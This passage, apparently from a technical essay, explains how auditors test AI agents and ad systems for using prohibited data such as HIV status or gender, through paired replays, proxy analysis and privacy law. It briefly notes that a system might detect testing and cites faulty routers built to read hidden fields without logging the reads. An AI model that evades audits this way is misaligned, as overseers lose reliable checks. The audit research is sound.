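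A permutation test then measures how easily chance could explain the result. Suppose there are ten patients, five of them with HIV, and the auditor calculates how much later the average slot is for those five than for the other five. There are 252 ways to choose which five patients to mark as HIV-positive. The p-value is the share of these choices that would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. If every patient with HIV got a later slot than every patient without it, only the actual assignment gives a gap that large, so the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%.

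Many common statistical tests assume that the units don't influence one another, but a permutation test remains valid when they do. In the clinic, they influence one another because a slot offered to one patient may no longer be free for the next. Tschantz and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's ads. In one experiment, browsers running alone saw 37 different ads over ten rounds, while those running alongside others saw 25.

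To see how much this matters, they ran 20 comparisons between groups of browsers they had treated identically. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison should look significant by chance. Each permutation test gave one significant result, while the chi-squared test, which assumes independence, gave 12.

A test can also miss a real effect if it measures the wrong thing. In each of 20 further runs, half the browsers first visited websites about cars. Counting the car-related ads that each browser saw detected a difference in 18 runs, but recording only whether a browser saw any such ad did not detect a difference in any run.

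### AdFisher

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, applied this approach with a tool called AdFisher. They could run only ten browsers at once, so they worked in blocks of ten and compared browsers only within a block. AdFisher also selects what to measure, by training a classifier on most of the data to predict a browser's group from its ads. It then tests the classifier's accuracy on the rest of the data, so that it doesn't mistake a chance pattern for an effect.

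In the best-known experiment, in May 2014, the gender on Google's Ad Settings page was set to female for half of 1,000 browsers and to male for the other half. All then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India*. The classifier identified the gender setting 93% of the time, with an adjusted p-value below 0.00005. The clearest sign of a male setting was a pair of ads from a career coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000, which Google showed 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

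Another experiment compared browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse with browsers that had waited instead. The first group received ads for one rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, and the second never received them. The ads differed significantly between the groups in all three variations of the experiment. But Google's Ad Settings page, which was supposed to show what Google had inferred about a user, listed no interests for either group. An auditor who relied on that page would have missed the effect of the visits on the ads.

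These experiments could not identify who was responsible. An advertiser might have asked for male viewers, or Google's system might have selected them. The auditor of a clinic has the same difficulty if the assistant relies on a scheduling service run by another company.

When Datta and colleagues repeated the gender experiment in July, they found no significant difference. The coaching ads had nearly disappeared, and their 48 appearances, all in the male group, were too few to establish an effect. The result therefore wasn't evidence that the system had stopped using gender. A system might also detect that it is being tested. All the browsers in an experiment shared an internet address, so Google could in principle have treated them differently from ordinary users.

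### Replaying a language-model agent

An auditor can often restart a language-model agent with the same conversation, record and calendar, which isn't possible with Google's advertising system. The auditor can then run the same booking twice, changing only the HIV field between runs.

The test software has to ensure that nothing else changes. *CITECHOICE* (2026) describes replays of a search agent with live search turned off. Before each replay, a program compares the altered conversation with the original and stops if it finds a change the researchers had not declared. All 452 trials passed this check. The clinic's auditor would also need a frozen copy of the calendar.

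Small differences in a test can change an agent's behaviour. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) varied details that should not affect whether an attack on an agent succeeds. In one benchmark, changing a random seed in Python altered up to 17% of an agent's results, because the seed determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. If the test software reordered a patient's record whenever it changed the HIV field, the auditor might attribute an effect of the order to HIV status.

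An agent's results can change between runs even when nothing else does. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated runs through companies' production services, 13.8% of the results changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The auditor therefore needs repeated runs with the same HIV value as a baseline.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a design with such a baseline. The researchers gave two DeepSeek models customer profiles that differed only in income, which the models were not allowed to use. They ran each model five times on each of three incomes under each of two kinds of pressure to break the rule, making 60 calls in all. In another 30 calls, the models were allowed to choose a product tier based on income. This control checks that the test can detect an influence when there is one.

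The auditor has to compare how often the assistant offers the last slot to patients with and without HIV, because counting how often paired runs disagree isn't enough. Suppose the assistant offers the slot to 50% of patients without HIV and 60% of patients with it. A run for a patient with HIV and a run for a patient without it disagree half the time, but so do two runs for patients without HIV.

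Bounite and Iklassov make this comparison more sensitive by using the same random orderings for both groups. The clinic's auditor could choose eight random orderings of the record and run many bookings with each, both with HIV in the record and without it. If HIV status had no effect, the difference between the two groups' rates of getting the last slot would be as likely to be positive as negative for each ordering. If patients with HIV got the last slot more often in all eight, the p-value would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.8%. In their tests, the researchers estimated from single runs that one defence lowered the rate of successful attacks by 4.5 or 1.8 percentage points, depending on the seed. Using eight shared orderings, they confirmed a reduction of 4.8 points.

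### Sharing the random draws

An auditor who can control the model's random numbers can use the same ones in both runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this method to compare two different models. Suppose the clinic's assistant draws a number between 0 and 1, and offers the last slot to a patient without HIV if the number is below 0.5, or to a patient with HIV if it is below 0.6. With shared draws, the paired runs differ exactly when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. If HIV status had no effect on the probabilities, the runs would never differ, so a single difference would refute noninterference, as long as nothing else varies between the runs.

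Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADELEDGER*, audit a router, a program that decides whether to pay for an answer from a larger language model. The router must not use the correct answer or the output of a model it has not yet paid for. The audit replays each decision with the same visible information and random draws, changes a hidden field, and checks whether the router acts differently. Starting both runs from the same seed may not keep the draws the same, because one run might use more random numbers than the other, so that later draws no longer match. The audit instead matches draws by request, step and position.

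The test used faulty routers written to read hidden fields without logging the reads. Checking the logs caught none of these faults. Adding paired replay caught 99.8% of them, with no false alarms on routers that worked correctly.

However, some of the faulty routers reacted only when two hidden fields changed together. Tests that changed one field at a time caught none of these, while tests that changed both caught 99.3%. In the clinic, the assistant might offer a patient the last slot only if both the HIV field and a referral letter show a positive status. For a patient without HIV, changing either one alone would have no effect. The auditor therefore has to change the prohibited information in every place it appears, separately and together.

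Hu and colleagues planted these faults themselves, so the detection rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. They also say that a pass applies only to the fields, steps and random draws they tested.

### How many pairs to test

If the auditor runs 3,000 independent pairs with shared random draws and finds no differences, they can be 95% confident that changing the HIV field alters the slot in less than about 0.1% of bookings. If the true share were *p*, the chance of seeing no differences would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of pairs. A clinic with 50,000 bookings a year could still have up to about 50 in which HIV status would affect the slot.

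The pairs have to be independent. If the auditor replayed only 30 patient records 100 times each, a deterministic assistant would give the same answer each time it saw a given record. The test would contain only 30 useful pairs, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

The result also applies only to the kind of booking that the auditor sampled. If 2% of bookings are extractions, 3,000 random pairs include about 60 extraction pairs. Even if the auditor finds no differences in those 60, the rate of differences for extractions could still be nearly 5%, so the auditor could easily miss an assistant that treats patients with HIV worse only for extractions. To get the 0.1% limit for extractions, the auditor has to test 3,000 extraction pairs.

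Without shared random draws, the auditor needs far more runs. Suppose 10% of patients without HIV get the last slot by chance. The auditor then needs about 15,000 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% among patients with HIV, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 10.1% takes about 1.4 million runs per group.

No number of passing tests proves noninterference. The assistant might use the HIV field only when a message contains a particular phrase, which a random sample of messages might not include. Tschantz and colleagues (2014) conclude that showing noninterference scientifically would require a theory of how the system works and a proof within that theory.

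Tests can still expose a faulty proof, or a correct proof about the wrong model. If changing only the HIV field changes the slot that the deployed assistant offers, and random variation can't explain the change, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. The auditor can replay both inputs to find out which.

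## How a proved agent can still use the information

A proof of noninterference covers only pairs of runs that differ in nothing except what the relation ≡ ignores, and it compares only the actions it lists. The prohibited information can still reach the agent through a proxy (the same information in another form) or by a route the model omits, and it can leave through an output the proof doesn't compare. Proxies are the most serious problem because they can defeat the purpose of a proof even when all the code works as intended.

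### A permitted field that reveals gender

Suppose the advertising network's database also records which of two magazines each visitor reads, and the network may use this field. One magazine has mostly female readers and the other mostly male, so the field matches a visitor's gender with probability *p*. If the network looks up the field and shows the ad that suits the magazine's typical reader, it earns 9 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, or 3 + 6*p* on average. It could instead show ad2 immediately and earn 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lookup earns more when 0.9 × (3 + 6*p*) > 7, which requires *p* to be above about 0.80.

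| *p* | Best plan | Expected reward | Women who see ad1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | Show ad2 at once | 7 | None |
| 0.90 | Look up, follow the magazine | 7.56 | 90% |
| 1.00 | Look up, follow the magazine | 8.1 | All |

The network has noninterference for the gender field in every row, because changing only that field changes neither the magazine nor the ad. But when *p* is 1, every visitor sees the ad they would have seen with no restriction. If the network receives the record anyway, as the clinic's assistant does, there is no delay to avoid and the threshold falls to 2/3.

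In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop using gender, age, zip code and several other profile fields in a tool that finds users similar to those on an advertiser's list. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, ran the same ad with the old and new versions of the tool. When the list they started from was made up of women, the ad's audience was 96.1% women with the old version and 91.2% with the new one. The researchers do not believe that Facebook built the new version incorrectly.

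Language models are good at this kind of inference. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to make 4,000 variants. From these lines, models recovered ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.925 to 0.997, and gender with 0.911 to 0.980. The models also tended to favour the lines associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The list of languages revealed the most about ethnicity, but in *Beyond the Name* (2026), models still recovered the target group about 76% of the time when the language fields were the same for everyone.

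### Association and influence

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use in terms of a program's intermediate computations. A program has proxy use if the result of one of these computations is strongly associated with the prohibited information and also influences the final output.

For an intermediate result *X* and prohibited information *Z*, the association is

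d(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − (H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)) ÷ H(*X*, *Z*)

H is entropy, as before, and H(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if *X* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent. The influence is the probability that the output changes when the program receives the intermediate result of another randomly chosen person and everything else stays the same. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

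If the network chooses ads by magazine, swapping one visitor's magazine for another's changes the ad half the time, so the influence is 0.5. The association is 0.36 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.16 when *p* is 0.8. An auditor who set ε at 0.2 would therefore miss a network that had just begun to profit from the proxy.

The association has to run in both directions because otherwise almost every model would fail. A customer's full purchase history may predict pregnancy, but a shop can select customers by a combination of purchases unrelated to pregnancy. Inspecting the program also exposes deliberate masking. Suppose a shop advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy, and adds enough other people who never look at ads. Receiving the ads may then be uncorrelated with pregnancy, but the code still checks for purchases that suggest it.

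Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- Letting the prohibited field affect the output counts as use.
- Replacing that field with a perfect prediction of it does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the program ignores does not change the verdict.
- A program passes if its inputs are independent of the prohibited information.

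To see the conflict, suppose a laboratory tosses a fair coin for each patient and reverses the HIV result if the coin lands heads. The resulting code reveals nothing about the result to anyone who doesn't know how the coin landed. One program uses the coin toss to recover the HIV result from the code, then uses the same toss to turn the result back into the code, which it outputs. Another program outputs the code directly. The requirements imply that the first program uses HIV status and the second doesn't, but the two always give the same output.

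The verdict therefore has to depend on how the program is written. A reviewer needs the code that runs, because an equivalent version could get a different verdict.

### Finding and repairing proxy use

The detection algorithm of Datta and colleagues uses sample data to measure the association and influence of every expression in a model. They tested it on a decision tree trained to predict income from census data about roughly 48,000 adults. The tree did not receive marital status, which they treated as prohibited. The algorithm found that the tree relied on "relationship status", which is nearly the same thing. After the researchers deleted that field and retrained the tree, it contained a new proxy made from age, sex and capital losses.

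Their repair procedure replaces part of the offending expression with a constant. It picks the change that reduces accuracy least among those that bring the association or influence below the threshold, then repeats the search. They prove that the final program has no proxy use above the thresholds except what a human reviewer has accepted. In one of their examples, a decision tree that predicted students' grades used short study time, which is a proxy for alcohol use. They considered this use acceptable because study time clearly matters for grades.

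The method requires the model's code, an honest owner, and representative data that include the prohibited information. It can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one, and Datta and colleagues leave deep learning models to future work. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extended the approach to linear regression and allows for inputs that a business necessity justifies.

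An average measure of association can also miss a field that exposes only a few people. Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients have HIV, and a billing code appears on the records of a tenth of them and nobody else. Every patient with the code has HIV, but the code's association with HIV status is only 0.08.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks instead for the single value, or range of values, that most strongly indicates membership of a group. If the group makes up a share π of the population, the test flags a field when the group's share among people with some value reaches

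*T* = *B*π ÷ (1 − π + *B*π)

The number *B* sets how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. With *B* = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population. For the clinic's patients with HIV it is about 16%, so the test flags the billing code. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, also proposes adjusting a flagged field instead of deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the length of a credit history so that very long histories no longer reveal a borrower's age.

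This test has gaps too. With *B* = 19, the magazine field passes until *p* reaches 0.95, well after the network starts following it. The test also checks one field at a time, so it would miss the combination of age, sex and capital losses.

### If everything is a proxy

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) argues that almost any two interesting variables have at least a weak correlation. A genetic test for the sickle cell allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia. Whether a variable counts as a proxy can also depend on the population, since a correlation might be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Tschantz concludes that any attempt to precisely define and eliminate proxy discrimination will either use an artificially narrow definition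 or rule out almost all classification.

This is a good argument against banning every correlate, but the clinic doesn't need such a ban. It can list the proxies it prohibits, such as antiretroviral drugs and viral load tests, and extend ≡ to merge records that differ in those as well. The proofs then cover the listed proxies as they cover the HIV field. The agent loses reward, as with any merging. If the advertising network merges the magazines, it goes back to showing ad2 and gets a reward of 7.

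The clinic should then train a separate model to predict HIV status from everything the scheduler can still see. If this model predicts well, the list is missing a proxy, and someone has to find out whether the scheduler uses it. If it predicts poorly, that is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the scheduler may be better at the inference than the test model. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect proxy discrimination to become a greater challenge as AI improves and data sets grow.

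When a language model makes the decision, there is no short program to analyze. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead removed the internal signal that a demographic cue produces while a model recommends films. In tests on three models, this worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But whether they could remove one cue's influence without disturbing others depended on the model and the attribute. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that removing internal signals for race reduced the bias that the names of historically Black colleges caused in résumé screening. Both papers report measured reductions, so neither result could replace the list of proxies in a proof.

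### Training, memory and feedback

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model on past bookings by staff who gave patients with HIV the last slot of the day. The clinic deletes the HIV field first, but the staff's decisions are still in the data, and the model can learn to give the last slot to anyone who takes antiretrovirals. Changing a new patient's HIV field has no effect, so the proof still succeeds. The clinic can fix this only by also removing the proxies for HIV from the training data, or by replacing the old slots with the ones its rule would have assigned.

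Training on a patient's own record can also break the assumption that both runs use the same model. Merging the prohibited information before training makes the assumption hold again, as long as the old slots stay fixed.

A supplier's training can matter as much as the clinic's. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones, and that alignment training changes the size of these effects. After a model update, a proof about the harness still holds, but earlier test results and proofs about the old weights do not carry over to the new model.

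Other inputs arrive while the agent runs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who noted that one agent may combine a base model, plugins, a retrieval system, a user's stored memory and sub-agents from different suppliers. They also warned that agents behave differently in a chain than alone. If a transport agent tells the clinic's assistant that a patient "usually comes from the HIV ward", a test that changes only the patient's record won't detect the assistant's use of that message. The auditor has to change the information in every connected system, and the clinic should treat messages from an unreviewed agent as prohibited information.

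Feedback can reveal prohibited information even if no database contains it. In the original advertising example, only the first ad earns anything, so a visitor's reaction to it is useless. Suppose instead that the network shows each visitor three ads, can repeat an ad, and earns the usual reward each time. Suppose also that half the visitors are women, and that women click on ad1 90% of the time and men 30%. A click on ad1 then raises the probability that the visitor is a woman from 50% to 75%, and no click lowers it to 12.5%.

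Showing ad2 three times is worth 7 + 6.3 + 5.67, or about 19.0. If the network shows ad1 first, then ad1 again after a click or ad3 otherwise, each later ad earns 7.8 on average before the discount. The total is 6 + 7.02 + 6.32, or about 19.3. The network therefore earns more by using the first ad to find out the visitor's gender, even though changing the gender entry while the clicks stay fixed would not change which ads it shows. The network can avoid using gender this way by treating "click" and "no click" as the same when it chooses later ads for that visitor, but then it can't learn anything else about the visitor's interests either.

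### Labels and code at the boundary

A harness can enforce only the labels it has. LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, treats unlabelled data as public and trusted. If the clinic adds a new source of referral letters and forgets to label it, the theorem still holds, but the letters can reach the scheduler. Giving unlabelled data the strictest label is safer, because a missing label then blocks a booking and someone notices.

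Exceptions in the harness can have the same effect as a wrong label. FIDES, Microsoft's harness, has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that they can have only limited influence. HIV status is such a value, so the clinic would have to leave this exception off, as Microsoft did in its own tests.

Code outside the verified part is another risk, as CaMeL's untracked retry loop showed. Adapters that convert data between formats are an obvious place to lose labels. A tester can check for this by putting a distinctive made-up word in every field and letter that should be restricted, then searching for it in everything the scheduler receives. This finds copied text but not paraphrases or inferences.

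### Timing

Most of the proofs leave out timing, but attackers can exploit timing leaks in practice. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's private encryption key over a local network by measuring how long the server took to respond. Message sizes can also leak information. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's encrypted responses from the sizes of its network packets.

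Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts treatment instructions before it offers a slot, and the draft takes four seconds longer for patients with HIV. Anyone who can time the replies may learn a patient's status. The delay can also change which slot the patient is offered, because another patient may take the 10:00 opening during those four seconds, and a proof that treats the calendar as fixed does not account for this change.

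The clinic can keep the slot from changing by reserving one before it drafts anything. To hide the delay, it can send every reply a fixed time after the patient's message, if the work always finishes by then. An auditor can check both measures by running the usual paired tests and comparing response times as well as slots.

Programs that share a processor need further protection, because one can slow another down by changing what is in a shared cache. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of seL4 that provides this protection by dividing the shared caches between partitions, clearing the remaining shared state at each switch, and making every switch take the same time.

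### Components that fail together

Connecting components can preserve noninterference if every component is deterministic. Each component's proof has to use the same definition of prohibited information and treat everything the component sends to the others as a visible action. If all the components receive matching inputs at one step, they send one another matching messages, so their inputs also match at the next step.

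Daryl McCullough showed in 1988 that two components can each satisfy a standard version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, yet form a system that violates it when they are connected. He proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which the combined system satisfies if each component does.

Reusing a random value can cause a similar failure. Suppose the laboratory sends the clinic the coded HIV result described earlier, and the booking system happens to use the same coin toss as the last digit of the patient's reference number. Each output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the patient's status, so each component has probabilistic noninterference. A scheduler that never sees the HIV field can still use the patient's status by offering the last slot whenever the two digits differ.

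| HIV status | Digit from booking system | Code from laboratory | Slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | First |
| Negative | 1 | 1 | First |
| Positive | 0 | 1 | Last |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | Last |

A reviewer who checked each field on its own would pass both, because neither digit alone is a proxy. Using separate random numbers and proving the property for both outputs together fixes the problem.

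Facebook's advertising system shows how a later stage can undo an earlier one. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave an ad for artificial intelligence jobs and an ad for supermarket jobs the same audience, balanced by age and gender. Facebook's delivery system showed the artificial intelligence ad mostly to young men and the supermarket ad mostly to middle-aged women.

In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed with the US Department of Justice to reduce such differences for housing ads. Meta's system measures the gender and estimated race of each ad's audience, then adjusts bids to bring the audience's makeup closer to that of the eligible users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. Corrections of this kind use information about gender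 and race to choose who sees an ad, so a rule that prohibits such use would need an exception for them.

### What a reviewer should demand in writing

The agent's owner should sign a statement on each of the following points and attach the evidence.

| Subject | What the owner should state | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited information | Every place it appears, including free text and blank fields | A search of real records |
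| Proxies | Which ones ≡ merges, which remain allowed, and why | An attempt to predict the prohibited information from all remaining inputs together |
| Visible actions | Every output the proof compares, including messages to other components and writes to memory | A list of all the agent's connections |
| Training | What data shaped the model, and whether past decisions in them used prohibited information | Model version and training records |
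| Memory and feedback | What carries over from one run to the next | Paired tests that also change earlier records |
| Labels | Who assigns them, and what happens to unlabelled data | Tests with planted words |
| Unverified code | Every adapter, retry loop and outside service that the proof trusts | The code, or the supplier's own statement |
| Timing | Whether the proof covers it and, if not, who could observe it | A comparison of response times |
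| Randomness | Where random numbers come from, and which components share them | The code that draws them |
| Composition | What each component assumes about the others | A proof or paired tests for the whole system |
| Exceptions | Every controlled release and its limit | A count of releases in use |
| Changes | Which updates make the proof invalid | The date and version of the last check |

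## What the law asks and what a proof can show

The owner of the clinic's assistant could prove noninterference, disclose every assumption behind the proof, and still break the law, because privacy laws regulate much of what happens to data before an agent acts. They also allow some actions that depend on restricted data.

### Reading a field is already processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the "processing" of personal data. Article 4 defines this as any operation on the data, such as collecting, storing, retrieving or consulting it. An agent that accesses personal data or keeps it in memory is therefore processing it, as the law firm Covington notes on its blog, Inside Privacy.

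Suppose the clinic is in the EU. Its scheduler loads each patient's whole record, including the HIV field, then offers the earliest slot long enough for the visit. Changing the HIV field never changes the slot, so the scheduler satisfies noninterference. But Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation rule, limits processing to the data that the purpose requires. The proof is evidence against the clinic, because the scheduler did not need to read a field that never affects the slot. Health data is also a special category under Article 9, so the clinic may process it only if one of a short list of conditions applies.

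Adding "reads the HIV field" to the list of visible actions doesn't help, because the scheduler reads the field for every patient, so the read appears in both runs and they still match. The clinic needs to show that no scheduling run reads the field. Like access control, this is a property of single runs, and one log entry of a read can disprove it. The clinic can enforce it by having the database omit the field from what it sends to the scheduler. If the scheduler also receives nothing computed from the field, noninterference follows.

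Storing data can break the law without affecting any action. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a database for testing and fixing errors. The court held that this use could be compatible with Digi's original purpose for collecting the data, but that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the work required. A noninterference proof about Digi's services could have succeeded even if Digi still had the old copy.

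### Purposes that people interpret

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, reprinted by the compliance firm Prighter, allows organisations to collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, organisations must tell people the purpose when they collect their data.

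If an organisation wants to use the data for something else, and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, including the organisation's relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a special category
- the possible consequences for the person
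- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

*Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, stresses that Article 6(4) is only a test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, and does not give an organisation a legal basis for processing.

Suppose the clinic collected a patient's HIV status for treatment. It could use that status to offer the patient a morning slot for a blood sample or the last slot of the day. Both uses violate noninterference, but they differ under Article 6(4). The morning slot is closely linked to treatment, benefits the patient, and requires the clinic to release only one yes-or-no value to the scheduler. A lawyer might well regard it as part of the original purpose. Putting patients with HIV last has no such link and harms them. The clinic can therefore use a failed proof to find which uses need a legal assessment,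 but someone still has to assess them.

The wording of a purpose is open to interpretation in a way that a reward function is not. Suppose the clinic tells patients that it uses their data "to manage your care", and its planner earns a reward for each visit of the right length. The clinic then adds a bonus for visits that insurers pay well for. Whether "managing your care" covers this bonus depends on what patients could reasonably expect and, if there is a dispute, on a regulator or a court. The partially observable Markov decision process specifies the rewards but not whether the stated purpose covers them. A ruling could also narrow the legal meaning of the purpose while the reward stayed the same. The proof would remain valid, but for a purpose that no longer matched the law.

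A purpose can also be so broad that it restricts nothing, as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on AI agents. If the clinic described its purpose as "running the clinic", the HIV field's label would permit using the field for scheduling and everything else the clinic does. The assistant could then schedule patients with HIV last even if the harness enforced the label perfectly.

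Minimisation requires judgement too. If the planner's best achievable reward is the same with and without a field, that is good evidence that the agent doesn't need the field. A higher reward with the field is much weaker evidence that the agent does need it. The advertising network earned more by looking up gender, but it could still advertise without it. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

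Formal proof is most directly useful for accountability. Under Article 5(2), the organisation is responsible for complying with these principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. A machine-checked proof is an unusually strong demonstration of the part it covers.

### Recent amendments

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act but did not change these GDPR articles. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed changes to the GDPR, one of which would treat further use for research, archiving or statistics as compatible without the Article 6(4) test. A clinic that wants to reuse its records for research should therefore check the wording in force. That change would not affect the analysis for choosing slots.

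The UK has reworded its version of the rule. Under *Chapter II Principles* of the UK GDPR, the comparison is with the purposes for which "the controller" (the organisation that decides how and why to process the data) collected the data. The rule applies whether the controller got the data from the person or from someone else. If a British clinic receives a patient's HIV status from a hospital, the label should therefore record why the clinic collected it, as well as any conditions the hospital set.

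### HIPAA

HIPAA permits the use of health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations", a broad category that covers quality reviews, staff training and general administration. Most marketing requires the patient's written authorisation.

Scheduling fits within treatment or operations, so HIPAA would probably not forbid the clinic from considering HIV status when it chooses a slot, but the clinic's own rule is stricter. The US dental practice that gave a patient with HIV the last appointment of the day faced a claim under disability discrimination law. A proof of noninterference would help the clinic most in defending against such a claim or in showing that it had kept a promise to its patients.

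HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, § 164.502(b), also requires a provider to make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to another provider for treatment but covers the clinic's internal uses. Under § 164.514(d), the clinic must identify which staff need access, to which categories of information, and on what conditions.

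The clinic can apply the same method to the assistant's components as it does to its staff. The scheduler needs the calendar and the length of the visit, while the component that drafts treatment instructions needs the HIV field. Once the clinic has divided the information this way, it can prove that the components follow that division. The proof cannot show whether the clinic's efforts were "reasonable."

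### The duties side by side

| Legal duty | Nearest formal element | What people still have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR: specified purpose, Article 5(1)(b) | The reward function, or a purpose label on the data | Whether it matches what the organisation told people |
| GDPR: no incompatible further use, Article 5(1)(b) | Noninterference for the actions that serve the new purpose | Whether a use that does affect those actions is incompatible |
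| GDPR: compatible further use, Article 6(4) | A controlled release | Whether the link, context, data, consequences and safeguards justify it |
| GDPR: minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | No run reads the field for this purpose | Whether a useful field is also necessary |
| GDPR: storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | A deletion deadline that every run meets | How long the purpose justifies keeping the data |
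| GDPR: accountability, Article 5(2) | The proof, its assumptions and the checker's output | Whether the deployed agent matches the model |
| HIPAA: permitted uses | An "only for" label that lists the purposes | Whether an action counts as treatment, payment or operations |
| HIPAA: minimum necessary | A limit on what each component can read | Which information is necessary and which efforts are reasonable |

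Noninterference appears in only one row. Access limits and deletion deadlines are properties of single runs, so the clinic can check them with ordinary logs if the logs are complete.

### The Spanish guidance

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published the most detailed official guidance on AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, in February 2026. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, so using one is never a purpose in itself. It recommends starting the legal analysis by imagining that a person does the same job. If an agent books an employee's business trips, the questions about purpose and necessity are the same as for an office assistant with access to the same calendar.

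The organisation has to design and document the agent's data flows, identifying the third parties behind each system and their legal roles. For the clinic, this documentation would show where the HIV field goes, including any outside company that runs the language model. It also helps with the proof, because a flow missing from the documentation may also be missing from the proof's model of the agent. The AEPD suggests analysing the code to verify that the organisation has declared every internal and external flow. The tools that check labels in ordinary programs could do part of this analysis.

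To illustrate minimisation, the guidance describes an agent that must check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. If the agent downloads the list, it processes every guest's data. It could instead ask the organiser about that one employee, or use a cryptographic method that reveals nobody's data. Each method gives the same yes-or-no answer, so a proof that compares only answers would not distinguish them.

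The AEPD also wants organisations to apply minimisation to each operation within a task. When an agent answers email, for example, the spelling check doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The clinic can separate its scheduling and treatment steps in the same way.

The AEPD pays particular attention to memory because one agent may serve several purposes. Its guidance separates information relevant to the whole organisation, to one kind of processing, to a single case and to an individual user. An agent could keep everything in one store and decide for itself what to use, or have a separate store for every case and user. The AEPD lets the organisation decide exactly how to divide memory, but wants it to be clear which data the agent may share between purposes. For example, a password that a user supplied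 for one purpose should not be available when the agent works on another.

Logs can undo this separation. If the clinic's scheduler and treatment component use the same language model, a log of the model's prompts would hold both sets of data. The AEPD advises that shared components keep no record of the content, and that each kind of processing keep its own log. It also wants enough records to repeat a decision, including the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. The clinic therefore has to set access rules and deletion dates for the audit records.

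The AEPD's guidance says that an agent must use data exclusively for the stated purpose, which is close to an "only for" restriction, though it doesn't mention noninterference. It warns against accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work, and notes that checks before deployment are fragile when the same input can lead to different actions over time. Proofs about a harness avoid part of this problem, but they depend on the harness and the labels staying unchanged, so the AEPD's advice to control every update matters for proofs too.

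### The other regulators and their critics

The ICO's report says agents may reuse information collected for another purpose, or infer special category data even when their task doesn't require it. An organisation whose agent might make such inferences needs a valid legal basis and has to tell people about them, or it can use technical measures to restrict them. A clinic scheduler that infers HIV status from a medication list would raise this issue even if it never reads the HIV field.

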